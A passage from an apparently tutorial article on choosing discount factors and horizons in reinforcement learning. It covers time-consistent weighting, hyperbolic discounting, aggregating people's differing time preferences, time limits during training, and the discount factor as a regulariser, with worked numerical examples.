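This kind of result assumes that the environment is *weakly communicating*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it eventually leaves under every policy. The bus engine and the two loops meet this condition, but the investment doesn't because the agent can't undo it.

A high γ normally makes learning expensive. In the hardest discounted problems, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the cube of the effective horizon. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023) shows that it grows only with the square when the effective horizon is at least H. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, use this to find a nearly best average policy from a number of samples proportional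 to

states × actions × H / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. An earlier reduction had ε³ in place of ε². To make the error ten times smaller, a designer now needs about 100 times as much data instead of 1,000 times. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) removes H and ε from the logarithmic factor as well.

These counts apply when the designer can sample any action in any state at will, as in a simulator. Zurek and Chen also acknowledge that their method needs H, or something like it, in advance to reach the best rate. So the designer still has to guess how long actions take to yield reward, but an estimate of H that is a few times too high only slows learning.

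### When the choice makes no difference

The designer can skip most of this work in three situations.

In the first case, actions have no later effects. Suppose a website shows each visitor one of three banners, the visitors are unrelated, and the site already knows how often people click on each banner. The best banner for this visitor is the same at γ = 0 and γ = 0.999. But if the site still has to learn the click rates, each choice also provides information that is useful later. Hutter reports that for any γ below 1, even an agent that handles this information perfectly can permanently settle on the wrong option, because the discounted benefit of testing the alternative is too small to justify the test.

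In the second, one plan's running total is never behind. This condition is weaker than having a higher reward at every date. Suppose one delivery route earns 3, 1, 2 and then repeats, and another earns 2 every time. The first earns less on the second day, but the running totals are 3, 4, 6 against 2, 4, 6, so it never falls behind. Let Dₜ be the difference between the running totals after the reward at step t. The difference between the discounted sums is then

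(1−γ) × (D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …)

which can't be negative if none of the D's are. The first route is therefore at least as good for every γ and every finite horizon. Its average can't be lower either, and in this case the averages are equal.

The third situation is when every γ under discussion is above the Blackwell threshold. For the bus engine, this includes every γ from 0.61 to 0.9999. It doesn't apply when there is a fixed last period, because in that period the manager should keep a worn engine whatever γ is, since nobody will use a new one.

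### The average and the value of the distant future

Hutter proves a more general connection between averages and discounting, which doesn't need an MDP or a γ near 1. It applies to any bounded stream of rewards and any sequence of weights that never rise and have a finite sum. At each date, the weights give a weighted average of all the rewards still to come. With ordinary discounting, this is (1−γ) times the discounted sum from that date on. If this weighted average converges as the date gets later, and the long-run average reward also exists, then its limit equals the long-run average.

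Either limit can exist when the other does not. In the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the long-run average is 1/2, but the discounted average is 1/(1+γ) when measured from just before a 1 and γ/(1+γ) from just before a 0. At γ = 0.9, it alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 as the starting point moves forward, so it has no limit.

Longer runs make the difference much larger. If the stream has one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, the long-run average is still 1/2. But the runs eventually become much longer than any fixed effective horizon, so the discounted average is close to 1 at the start of a late run of 1s and close to 0 at the start of a late run of 0s. Hutter shows that the discounted average would converge to 1/2 if the weight at date k were 1/(k(k+1)), because the agent's effective horizon would then grow in proportion to its age.

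The theorem is about the value of a single stream, so it doesn't imply that a discounting agent will choose the plan with the best average. In the two-loop example, an agent with γ = 0.8 still takes the first loop every time it reaches the junction.

### A quick check for single decisions

If the only question is when to collect one reward, Tannira and Bettencourt's waiting rule is faster than drawing curves. Under this rule, the agent waits while the reward's percentage growth rate is above the discount rate, then collects it. This works because the discounted value is the reward multiplied by its weight, so the discounted value grows at the reward's growth rate minus the discount rate. For an agent with a discount factor γ, the discount rate per step is −ln γ, or about 1−γ when γ is close to 1.

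If the reward starts at zero and grows by the same amount each step, like the timber in the plot of trees, the agent should collect it after 1/(−ln γ) steps, which is about 100 at γ = 0.99. If the reward always grows faster than the discount rate, the agent should keep waiting and will never collect it. If it always grows more slowly, the agent should collect it immediately.

The rule reverses for losses, so an agent should put off a loss that grows more slowly than its discount rate. Suppose a repair gets 4 per cent more expensive every year. An agent with a yearly γ of 0.95 has a discount rate of about 5 per cent, so it postpones the repair every year, and after 50 years the bill is seven times as high. With a γ of 0.97, the agent would pay now. Tannira and Bettencourt compare this kind of postponement to runaway personal or national debt.

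The rule can mislead when growth comes in jumps. If a reward stays at 10 for nine steps and rises to 30 at the tenth, it isn't growing now, so an agent following the simplest form of the rule would take the 10. But at γ = 0.95, the 30 is worth about 18 today. Comparing the two dates directly is safer in such cases. The later reward is better if it is more than (1/γ)^n times the earlier one, where n is the number of steps between them.

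This comparison gives the right answer for the two loops, where doubling the reward is worth a four-step wait if γ is above 0.841, but only because both loops take five steps. Suppose the first loop took one step and gave a reward of 1 each time. An agent with γ = 0.9 that compared just the next two rewards would wait for the 2, which is worth 1.31 today. But repeating the short loop is worth 10, while repeating the long one is worth only 3.2. When the agent can choose again after collecting a reward, waiting also delays every later reward, so the designer has to go back to comparing whole policies.

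## Check that the agent will keep to its plan

An agent gets the return it calculated for a plan only if it still follows the plan at the later steps. Some ways of weighting the future make an agent abandon its plan, even when nothing unexpected happens. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case. An agent can have 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At the start it uses a discount factor of γ = 0.95, so the two rewards are worth 85.7 and 89.6, and it plans to wait for the 110. One step later it uses γ = 0.75. The rewards are now worth 56.3 and 46.4, so it chooses the 100 instead.

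An agent that turns back because a bridge has collapsed is still keeping to its plan. A policy specifies an action for every situation, so the best plan at the start already included turning back if the bridge was down.

### The same offer on two dates

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that people often confuse. Suppose someone faces these choices:

- **Now:** today, she chooses between $100 today and $110 in a week.
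- **Planned:** today, she chooses between $100 in four weeks and $110 in five.
- **On the day:** four weeks from today, she chooses between $100 that day and $110 a week later.

*Stationarity* means she gives the same answer to Now and Planned, so today's ranking doesn't change when both rewards are delayed equally. *Time consistency* means she gives the same answer to Planned and On the day, so she does what she intended. *Time invariance* means she gives the same answer to Now and On the day, because only the delay until each reward matters, not the calendar date.

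Any two of these properties imply the third. If Now matches Planned, and Planned matches On the day, then Now matches On the day, and the same reasoning works for the other two pairs. Halevy's proof applies this chain to all amounts and dates. Millner and Heal (2018) extend the result to whole streams in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*.

Many experiments on impatience include only the Now and Planned questions. These test stationarity, but people often read the results as evidence about whether plans last. Halevy asked economics students in weekly classes all three questions, with real payments. Their choices between $100 and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later showed how much each student needed to be paid for waiting.

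| Properties that a student's choices satisfied | Students (of 117) |
|---|---|
| All three | 41 |
| Stationarity only | 25 |
| Time invariance only | 12 |
| Time consistency only | 15 |
| None | 24 |

The 56 time-consistent students were 48 per cent of the total, or almost 60 per cent if a $1 difference counts as no change. Stationarity was a poor guide to which students were time-consistent. Judging consistency from the first two questions would have misclassified 40 students: 25 who looked consistent but changed their minds, and 15 who looked inconsistent but didn't.

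Some students may have changed their answers because they were short of cash. On at least one of the two dates, 25 students took the immediate $100 whatever the later offer, and only 4 of them had time-invariant choices. A student with an empty bank account has a good reason to want money today and may not have been able to foresee the shortage four weeks earlier, so some of the apparent inconsistency may be a response to new information.

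The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* argues that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none. This seems right from a designer's point of view. An agent whose patience depends on the date may still be useful, but one that keeps abandoning its own plans wastes its preparations for them.

### Which weights are consistent

Exponential discounting, also called geometric discounting, makes each weight γ times the one before. It is the only consistent kind if the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, which amounts to assuming time invariance. Textbooks and papers often leave out this condition, without which the claim is false. Gan and colleagues also leave it out, and credit the claim to the economist Robert Strotz, who published the result in 1955.

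Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, drop that assumption and let the agent use a different list of weights at every date. They show that the agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if its weights at each later date are the original weights for the remaining dates, all multiplied by the same number.

Such weights are consistent because multiplying them all by 5, say, multiplies the remaining value of every plan by 5 and leaves their ranking unchanged.

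To see why nothing else works, suppose the original weights for two future dates are 0.8 and 0.4. At the start, the agent prefers a reward of 1 on the earlier date to 1.9 on the later one, since 0.8 is more than 0.76. Now suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.5 when the earlier date arrives. The larger reward is then worth 0.95, so the agent waits for it. Whenever the ratio between two weights changes, the agent reverses its choice between some pair of rewards, because the ratio of those rewards lies between the old ratio of the weights and the new one. A consistent agent must therefore keep the ratio between every pair of weights the same, so it can only change the weights by multiplying them all by the same number.

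To derive Strotz's result, let f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on be the weights for rewards 0, 1, 2 and more steps away. At step 0, the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 have weights f(1), f(2) and f(3). At step 1, the same rewards have weights f(0), f(1) and f(2). If one list is a multiple of the other, then f(1)/f(0) = f(2)/f(1) = f(3)/f(2), and so on. Each weight is the same fraction of the one before, so the weights are exponential.

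To check quickly whether the agent will keep to its plan, the designer can take the weights it will give to rewards when it plans at a later date, and divide each by the original weight for a reward on the same date. The agent is consistent if all the ratios are equal.

| Weights | Stationary | Time-invariant | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, fixed γ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed lifetime: full weight up to a set last date, then none | No | No | Yes |
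| Moving horizon: full weight for the next H steps, then none | No | Yes | No |
| Hyperbolic: 1/(1 + κn) for a reward n steps away | No | Yes | No |
| 1/k² for date k, counted from the agent's first step | No | No | Yes |
| Geometric, but γ changes from step to step | Yes | No | No |

No row could have exactly two yeses, because any two of the properties imply the third.

An agent with a fixed lifetime of 100 steps and an agent with a moving horizon of 100 steps both start by counting the same 100 steps. At step 60, the agent with the fixed lifetime counts the 40 remaining steps, as it always intended to. The agent with the moving horizon counts the next 100 steps, including 60 that it originally ignored.

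The last row of the table is a reason not to raise γ as an agent gets older. An agent that moves from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 will overturn plans it made earlier, which is a problem for a designer who wants an agent to become more patient with experience.

The 1/k² weights do this consistently. Hutter's weights of 1/(k(k+1)), from the comparison with averages, are nearly the same and easier to add up. The weights from date k onwards add up to 1/k, and those from date 2k onwards add up to 1/(2k), so half of the remaining weight always falls on the next k steps. At age 10, an agent gives half its remaining weight to the next 10 steps, and at age 100 it gives half to the next 100. Hutter suggests that people are somewhat similar, since they rarely plan further ahead than they have already lived.

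At date 10, this agent will wait until date 20 only for a reward at least 3.8 times as large. At date 100, it will wait ten steps for a reward 1.21 times as large. The agent has become more patient, as it expected, but it keeps to its plan because even at date 10 it would have accepted 1.21 times as much at date 110 in place of a reward at date 100.

The drawback is that the agent needs a clock that never restarts. If an engineer replaces the agent at date 1,000 and sets the new one's clock to date 1, the new agent will be as short-sighted as the old one was at first, and may drop long projects that the old one had nearly finished.

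### Always about to act

A moving horizon can make an agent postpone forever. Lattimore and Hutter show this with the waiting problem, where a single payoff grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on as the agent waits. An agent that counts only the current reward and the next one always plans to collect at the next step, so it never gets anything.

Lengthening the moving horizon doesn't help, because it still shifts forward at every step. An agent with a fixed lifetime or a constant discount factor γ does collect the reward.

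Limited look-ahead is common. Programs for games such as chess often search a fixed number of moves ahead, then choose again after every move. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious inconsistency seems rare in practice, presumably because few strategic games have a reward that keeps growing while the player waits. Maintenance and investment problems can have such a reward. A designer who uses limited look-ahead for these problems should run the agent for much longer than its horizon and check whether it ever completes the action it keeps planning.

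A small inconsistency does little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on how much an agent can lose, measured with its starting weights, if it keeps replanning with slightly different ones. The limit depends on how much the weights change from step to step. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that ignores everything more than 100 steps away loses at most about 0.0005 out of a possible return of 10. If it ignores everything more than 10 steps away, the limit is about 7, which is too high to be much use. Rounding errors in γ are harmless because they also change the weights very little.

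### Hyperbolic discounting and unknown risks

Many people say they would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Exponential discounting can't produce both answers, because each extra day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor. Psychologists and economists often describe such preferences with *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives a reward n days away the weight 1/(1 + κn), where a larger κ means more impatience.

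With κ = 0.2, waiting from today until tomorrow reduces the weight from 1 to 0.83, but waiting from day 30 to day 31 reduces it only from 0.143 to 0.139. The person's choice on day 30 depends on whether they restart the weights at 1 that day.

| | $100 on day 30 | $110 on day 31 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged today | 14.3 | 15.3 | Wait |
| Judged on day 30, starting the weights again | 100 | 91.7 | Take the $100 |
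| Judged on day 30, keeping the original weights | 100 | 106.9 | Wait |

The figures in the bottom row are 7 times those in the top row, as Lattimore and Hutter's condition requires. So hyperbolic weights alone don't make a plan fail. The plan fails because the person applies the full impatience about "today" to each new day.

There can be a good reason to keep the original weights. In 1998, Peter Sozou suggested that hyperbolic discounting may be a response to the kind of constant but unknown hazard discussed earlier, as when someone doesn't know how likely it is that a promised payment won't be made. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) sets out how beliefs about the hazard change.

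Suppose the person's beliefs about the hazard follow a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, which has a mean of α/β. The chance that the offer still stands after t days, averaged over the possible hazards, is

(1 + t/β)^(−α)

With α = 1 and β = 5, this is 1/(1 + 0.2t), the same hyperbola as before. The expected hazard starts at 20 per cent a day. If the offer is still open after t days, the new belief is also a gamma distribution, with β + t in place of β. After 30 days, the expected hazard is therefore 1/35, or about 2.9 per cent a day. Waiting one more day for an extra $10 is now worthwhile, as the person could have predicted on the first day.

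Her preferences are time-consistent but neither stationary nor time-invariant. Halevy says Sozou's model could explain the 15 students in this group. For example, a student might doubt at first that the experimenter will pay, and worry less once payments have arrived. But only 8 of the 15 were more impatient about today than about later. Halevy suggests that some of the others expected to miss more classes near the end of term.

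The explanation works only if surviving for 30 days reveals something about the risk she faces next. If a different stranger makes a new offer on day 30, she has learned nothing about whether that stranger will pay, so she can reasonably start the weights again. This doesn't break her earlier plan, which was about the original stranger's promise.

An agent that learns about a hazard in this way needs to know how much time has passed. Schultheis and colleagues divide the chance of surviving to a later date by the chance of having survived so far, which rescales the original weights. Their best policy therefore depends on both the state and the elapsed time. An earlier method, from *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), solves the problem for many values of γ and combines the answers. Schultheis and colleagues object that its policy doesn't change over time, so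 it can't reproduce reversals. For the same reason, it can't represent someone who grows more confident in an offer the longer it survives.

Hyperbolic weights also bring back the problem of infinite totals, because 1, 1/1.2, 1/1.4 and so on have no finite sum. Schultheis and colleagues show that, with bounded rewards, α has to be greater than 1 to keep the total finite.

### One agent for patient and impatient people

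An agent can also be inconsistent when everyone it serves is consistent. Suppose it serves two people who receive the same rewards. One discounts with γ = 0.9 and the other with γ = 0.5, and the designer averages their values equally. The averaged weights are 1 for a reward now, 0.7 for the next step and 0.53 for the step after that.

The agent can have a reward of 1 at the next step or 1.4 at the step after. At the start, these rewards are worth 0.70 and 0.742, so it plans to wait. When the next step arrives, the 1 is worth 1 and the 1.4 is worth 0.98, so it takes the 1 instead of waiting.

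Neither person has changed their mind. The patient one always wants to wait, and the impatient one always wants the 1.

| | Patient person's gain from waiting | Impatient person's loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Judged at the start | 0.234 | 0.15 |
| Judged one step later | 0.26 | 0.30 |

As the rewards come closer, the impatient person's amount doubles while the patient person's rises by a ninth. An equal average therefore matches the patient person's preference when the rewards are distant and the impatient person's when they are near. The group's discount factor from one step to the next rises from 0.7 towards 0.9 as the delay gets longer.

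In 2001 the economist Martin Weitzman used this effect to argue for social discount rates that fall over time. He asked more than 2,000 economists which rate they favoured, and their answers averaged about 4 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If those answers follow a gamma distribution, the formula in Tannira and Bettencourt gives a benefit 100 years away a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.018 at a constant 4 per cent. The annual discount rate falls from 4 per cent to about 1.2 per cent over the century.

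Averaging over economists' discount rates works the same way as averaging over an unknown hazard, but the later updating may differ. Surviving for 40 years is evidence that the hazard is low, but not that the economists who favoured low rates were right about how much later people matter.

The UK Treasury's standard discount rate falls from 3.5 to 3 per cent after year 30, which can lead a government to abandon its plan. Suppose it has to choose between a benefit in year 40 and one that is 1.38 times as large in year 50. Today's schedule applies 3 per cent to the ten years between them, so the later benefit has to be at least 1.34 times as large, and waiting is better. If analysts restart the schedule in year 40, they will apply 3.5 per cent to those ten years. The later benefit would then have to be 1.41 times as large, so they will take the earlier one. They could keep to the original plan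 by using 3 per cent, but they would then apply 3 per cent to the old project and 3.5 per cent to a new one with benefits in the same years.

### Whether groups must be inconsistent

In *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv study cases like the two people above. They prove that if people differ at all in their time preferences, every way of combining those preferences is time-inconsistent unless it lets one person decide everything or passes over an option that would be better for someone and worse for nobody.

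They also show that voting can lead to cycles, so it doesn't avoid the problem. A cycle arises, for example, when we add a plan D to the two plans from the earlier example of a mine with a clean-up bill. Plan A pays 1 immediately; plan B pays 0, then 6, then −8; and plan D pays 0, then 2.6, then 0.

| Voter | Plan A | Plan B | Plan D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.52 | A, B, D |
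| γ = 0.4 | 1 | 1.12 | 1.04 | B, D, A |
| γ = 0.9 | 1 | −1.08 | 2.34 | D, A, B |

The group prefers A to B, B to D, and D to A, each by two votes to one. Whichever plan it picks, a majority would prefer another.

Millner and Heal reply that Jackson and Yariv's proof of inconsistency uses too strong a definition, which counts a group as consistent only if its preferences are both stationary and time-invariant. A group whose members have different discount factors can't have stationary preferences, since stationarity requires a single discount factor. But it can still be consistent if it gives up time invariance.

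To do this, it has to carry the original weights forward. If person i starts with a share wᵢ of the influence and has discount factor γᵢ, then after t steps that share must be proportional to

wᵢ × γᵢᵗ

In the two-person example, the patient person's share of the influence rises from 50 per cent to 64 per cent after one step. The agent then values waiting at 0.643 × 1.26 + 0.357 × 0.7 = 1.06, compared with 1 for not waiting, so it waits as planned. But the patient person's share reaches 95 per cent after five steps and 99.7 per cent after ten.

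Millner and Heal defend this with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient, and a planner divides the money equally between them. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share. A time-invariant planner would look only at the future, so it would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would find this unfair. A time-consistent planner would leave Bertha's savings alone, in effect counting the enjoyment Ada has already had.

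The defence is convincing for the twins, but less so for the two people who share an agent. The impatient person loses influence after one step, even though neither has received anything yet, because the formula depends on how much time has passed and not on what anyone got. A designer can still justify the formula as a bargain that both would have accepted at the start, when the impatient person cared little about later steps. If the agent may run for years, the designer should make sure that both people understand the bargain.

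Millner and Heal think time invariance describes successive generations more realistically. If a country finds oil, the people alive in each period will decide how much to extract according to their own views, and earlier generations won't be there to object. They don't claim that the decision ought to work this way.

The experimental evidence is also open to both readings. In the working-paper version of *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) report that three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of a group gave extra weight to the present, and that under 2 per cent were time-consistent. Millner and Heal point out that participants in the published experiment never returned to an earlier decision. For example, they chose between 105 now and 160 one period later, and between the same amounts with both delayed by one more period. This tests stationarity, as does asking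 only about Now and Planned. Millner and Heal also discuss a study of household spending, which rejects the model with one shared discount factor but finds considerable support for consistent households in which each member's influence changes over time.

For a reinforcement learning agent, keeping the original weights changes what the reward has to depend on. Suppose that the two people now have different rewards, r₁ for the patient one and r₂ for the impatient one. Apart from a constant, the sum of their discounted returns equals a single discounted return with γ = 0.9 and this reward at step t:

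r₁ + (5/9)ᵗ × r₂

An event that benefits the impatient person is worth less to the agent at step 10 than at step 0, even if the state is the same. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express this unless the state includes the time. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) takes its title from this result. As with the nursery's rule about treats, the designer can fix this by adding a number to the state, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by 5/9 at each step.

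A designer who combines a long-term objective with a short-term one faces the same choice, even if only one person is involved. Giving both objectives the same γ avoids the choice.

### If the weights will change anyway

Sometimes a designer can't choose consistent weights. The agent may have to copy a person's impatience, or each new board of directors may set its own discount rate. Lattimore and Hutter compare three ways for such an agent to act:

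- **Naive:** at each step, it finds the best plan by its current weights and takes the first action, without expecting to change its mind.
- **Committed:** it finds the best plan by its starting weights and sticks to it.
- **Sophisticated:** it predicts what it will do at later steps, and chooses its best action now given those predictions.

The agent for the two people originally chose between a reward of 1 at the next step and 1.4 at the step after. The differences show up if, at the start, it can also choose to take a reward of 0.72 immediately and get nothing later.

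| Agent | What it does | Value by the starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Turns down the 0.72 to wait for the 1.4, then takes the 1 | 0.70 |
| Committed | Turns down the 0.72 and waits for the 1.4 | 0.742 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that it would take the 1, so accepts the 0.72 | 0.72 |

The sophisticated agent would give up as much as 0.022 for a way to commit itself to waiting, such as a contract that removes the option of taking the 1. The naive agent would give up nothing for the contract, because it believes it will wait anyway. The losses are larger in Lattimore and Hutter's own example, where a committed agent gets 9, a sophisticated one 8 and a naive one 5.

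Commitment is usually the simplest solution in software. The designer stores the starting weights and the time elapsed, and the agent keeps using them, which makes it time-consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's condition. Whether it is right to commit depends on whose later preferences are overridden. A woman who asks a savings program to ignore her future requests for early withdrawals binds only herself, but a board that does the same with a company's reserves binds its successors.

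A sophisticated agent needs an accurate forecast of the weights it will use, but it doesn't need control over its later steps. For a task with a last step, the program works backwards, finding what the agent will do at the last step, then at the one before, and so on to the present. Game theorists would call the result a *subgame perfect equilibrium* among the agent's selves at different steps, meaning that none of them could do better by changing only its own action.

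Lattimore and Hutter prove that an endless problem also has at least one such equilibrium, provided the distant future carries little enough value. There may be several, and the waiting problem with a two-step horizon has exactly two. The agent waits if it expects to collect the larger reward at the next step, but collects now if it expects to wait at the next step, because it then sees nothing to gain from waiting. Both equilibria therefore alternate between collecting and waiting, one starting with a step for collecting and the other with a step for waiting. An agent that can choose between them will wait once and then collect 2/3, whereas the naive agent gets nothing.

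A sophisticated agent can also behave in ways that would puzzle an observer. Gan and colleagues describe one that uses γ = 0.1 at the first step and γ = 0.8 from then on. An agent that always used 0.1 would stay where it is, and one that always used 0.8 would move to a second state. The sophisticated agent instead takes a reward of 4 now and moves to a third state, where it receives 3 at every step, because it predicts that its patient later self would give up the next reward for the sake of later ones.

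Finding such a policy can take a lot of computation. Gan and colleagues show that, when γ varies over time, even deciding whether a given first action belongs to some equilibrium is *EXPTIME-hard*. In the worst cases, the time needed grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem, whereas an ordinary MDP with a fixed γ can be solved in polynomial time. They also give a method for finding approximate equilibria, in which the agent's self at each step could gain at most a small amount by acting differently. Lattimore and Hutter see the choice between several equilibria as another reason to use consistent weights.

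## Set the horizon, and see what a short one does

An agent may keep to its plan and still do badly, because the plan took no account of anything far off. Such an agent is *myopic*: it gives little or no weight to consequences beyond a short time. Suppose it can take a reward of 1 now or wait 30 steps for a larger one. What it does depends on the source of the myopia:

- **Low γ:** at γ = 0.9, a reward 30 steps away has a weight of 0.042, so the agent waits only if the larger reward is above about 24.
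- **Short episode:** an *episode* is one run of the task, after which the environment resets. If episodes last 100 steps, an undiscounted agent waits for a reward of 2 at step 50. At step 80 it takes the 1, because the larger reward would come after the end.
- **Limited look-ahead:** an agent that searches 20 steps ahead takes the 1 at any step, however large the other reward is.

A designer can run a few trials to find out why an agent takes the earlier reward of 1. Making the later reward a thousand times larger changes the choice only if the cause is a low γ. Offering the same choice earlier in the run changes it only if the cause is a short episode. If the larger reward is moved from 30 steps away to 15, the agent with limited look-ahead will wait for anything above 1, while the agent with γ = 0.9 will still wait only if the reward is above about 5.

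The remedies differ too, because raising γ doesn't help an agent whose search stops after 20 steps. That agent needs a longer search or, like a chess program, an estimate of how good its position is when the search stops. With limited look-ahead, the horizon also keeps moving, which can make the agent drop its plans.

### What happens near the end

The best action can depend on how much time is left before a fixed last step, as the two loops showed. A bus manager who doesn't discount should keep a worn engine in the last period. With two periods left, the manager should replace it, because keeping it gives 0.4 and replacing it gives −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. If a new engine cost 1.1 instead of 0.5, the manager should not replace engines in the last three periods.

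No policy that depends only on the mileage can do this. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that control theorists had long known this, but reinforcement learning researchers and the designers of their standard test tasks had largely overlooked it. In one example, an agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 for the jump and −1 at every later step. In a ten-step episode, the best plan is to stay for nine steps and then jump, but an agent that can't tell how much time is left does best never to jump.

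Another of their examples is a car in a queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8, but has a 0.1 chance of a crash that ends the episode. The only reward is for reaching the exit. With one place to go and one step left, the driver should overtake. With two steps left, waiting first and then overtaking if necessary succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, while overtaking straight away gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. So the driver should overtake only when time is short, and Pardo and colleagues' agent learned to do this when its input included the time left. Without that input, it learned a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking that varied with the random numbers used in training.

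Pardo and colleagues also tried a standard learning method on a set of simulated robots, with and without the time left as an input. Including it often improved the results considerably, especially at γ = 1, where the version without it often broke down. A one-legged robot given the time left in a 300-step run learned to hop forward and then dive at the end, which they call a "photo finish". That is the right thing to do if only the distance after 300 steps matters, but not if the robot is supposed to keep hopping, because the dive ends in a fall.

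Many time limits are used only in training, where frequent resets give the agent more varied experience. The real task continues past the limit, so the learning program must not treat the limit as the end of the task. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for as long as it stays up, and γ is 0.99, so staying up indefinitely is worth 100. If the program treats the time limit as a real ending, it values the robot's position at the last step at 1. When the robot is in the same position earlier in an episode, the program values it at 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The program's final estimate for that position is some average of the two.

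The solution is to add the estimated value of the last state whenever a time limit ends an episode, and leave it out only when the task itself ends, as when the robot falls. Short episodes then don't have to make an agent myopic. With this change, Pardo and colleagues trained a one-legged robot on episodes of 200 steps, and it then hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

### Finite savings plans and turnpikes

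Economists found the same end effect in savings plans with a fixed last year, which Sukhamoy Chakravarty studied in 1962. Such a plan uses up all the capital unless it requires a final stock, because leftover capital adds nothing to the welfare the plan counts.

Suppose a society has capital of 100 that earns 5 per cent a year, a plan for 50 years, δ = 0 and η = 1. The best plan is to divide the remaining capital by the number of years left and spend that amount each year, which means a fiftieth in the first year, half in the second-last year and everything in the last. Capital grows to about 173 around year 30 and then falls to zero. People in year 51 have nothing, although the plan gave equal weight to welfare in each of its 50 years. Setting aside 8.7 at the start would leave them the original 100, because it grows to that amount in 50 years, and would lower spending by only 8.7 per cent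 in every year of the plan.

The bus manager's plan is less sensitive to the end. In a plan of 100 periods, the manager acts differently from someone who plans for ever only in the last period. *Turnpike theorems* give conditions under which a long plan has this property. Usually, the best plan moves towards a certain level of capital, stays near it for most of the time and leaves it only towards the end. The theorems are named after American toll motorways, which are worth joining on a long journey wherever it starts and finishes.

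The 50-year savings plan has no turnpike of this kind. Capital always earns the same return and nobody discounts, so there is no level of capital worth staying near, and a 100-year plan would halve the first year's spending compared with the 50-year plan. Discounting limits the effect of a longer horizon. With a yearly γ of 0.95, the society should spend 5.4 per cent of its capital in the first year of a 50-year plan and 5.0 per cent in that of a 100-year plan.

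A designer can choose a horizon by solving the problem for a short one, then doubling it and checking whether the first action changes. Only the first action has to be right if the agent will plan again later. If that action stays the same over several doublings, a longer horizon would probably add computing time without changing it. This doesn't prove that the horizon is long enough, because a large loss, such as a clean-up bill, may fall just beyond the longest one tried.

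### When a shorter horizon gives better results

When an agent has an exact model of its environment, planning with a shorter horizon than the real one never improves the plan and may make it worse. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss. But an agent usually has to estimate its model from data. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, by Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, shows that a shorter horizon can then produce a better policy, even judged over the real, longer horizon.

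This happens because a long horizon magnifies small errors in the model. Suppose a machine can start in fast mode, which earns 20 immediately, or careful mode, which earns nothing immediately. Either way, it then settles into a good state that earns 1 per step for ever or a bad state that earns 0. At γ = 0.99, the good state adds 99 to the return. The agent estimates the chance of reaching the good state from ten trials of each mode.

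| True chance of the good state (fast, careful) | Better mode at γ = 0.99 | Wrong choices when planning with γ = 0.99 | Wrong choices when planning with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | Fast | 13% | 0% |
| 50%, 80% | Careful | 40% | 100% |

In the first row, the modes differ only in that fast mode gives an immediate reward of 20. But if careful mode happens to reach the good state three more times in ten trials than fast mode, the agent with γ = 0.99 values the apparent advantage at 0.3 × 99 = 29.7 and gives up a guaranteed 20 for it. At γ = 0.9 the good state is worth only 9, so no chance result can make careful mode look better. In the second row the advantage is real, but the agent with γ = 0.9 still always chooses fast mode.

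Choosing the wrong mode loses 20 in the first case and 9.7 in the second, so planning with γ = 0.9 is better on average only if more than about 70 per cent of such choices are like the first. With 100 trials of each mode, the agent planning with γ = 0.99 chooses wrongly about 0.2 per cent of the time in the first case and 7 per cent in the second, so there is hardly any reason to plan with 0.9.

Statisticians call this *regularisation*, which means accepting some bias to avoid mistaking noise for a pattern. According to the theory of Jiang and colleagues, a lower γ does this by shrinking the set of policies that could come out best, which leaves fewer chances for a bad policy to look good by luck.

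Model errors also accumulate over a limited look-ahead. If each predicted step has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, a ten-step prediction is entirely right 82 per cent of the time and a fifty-step prediction 36 per cent. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore sets the look-ahead for each state according to how much error the model has built up around that state. In its experiments, this made learning considerably more efficient.

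### Which penalty a lower discount factor applies

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same thing happens in *temporal-difference learning*, which improves its estimates of values step by step without building a model. After a reward r and a move from state s to state s′, this method shifts its estimate V(s) in proportion to

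r + γV(s′) − V(s)

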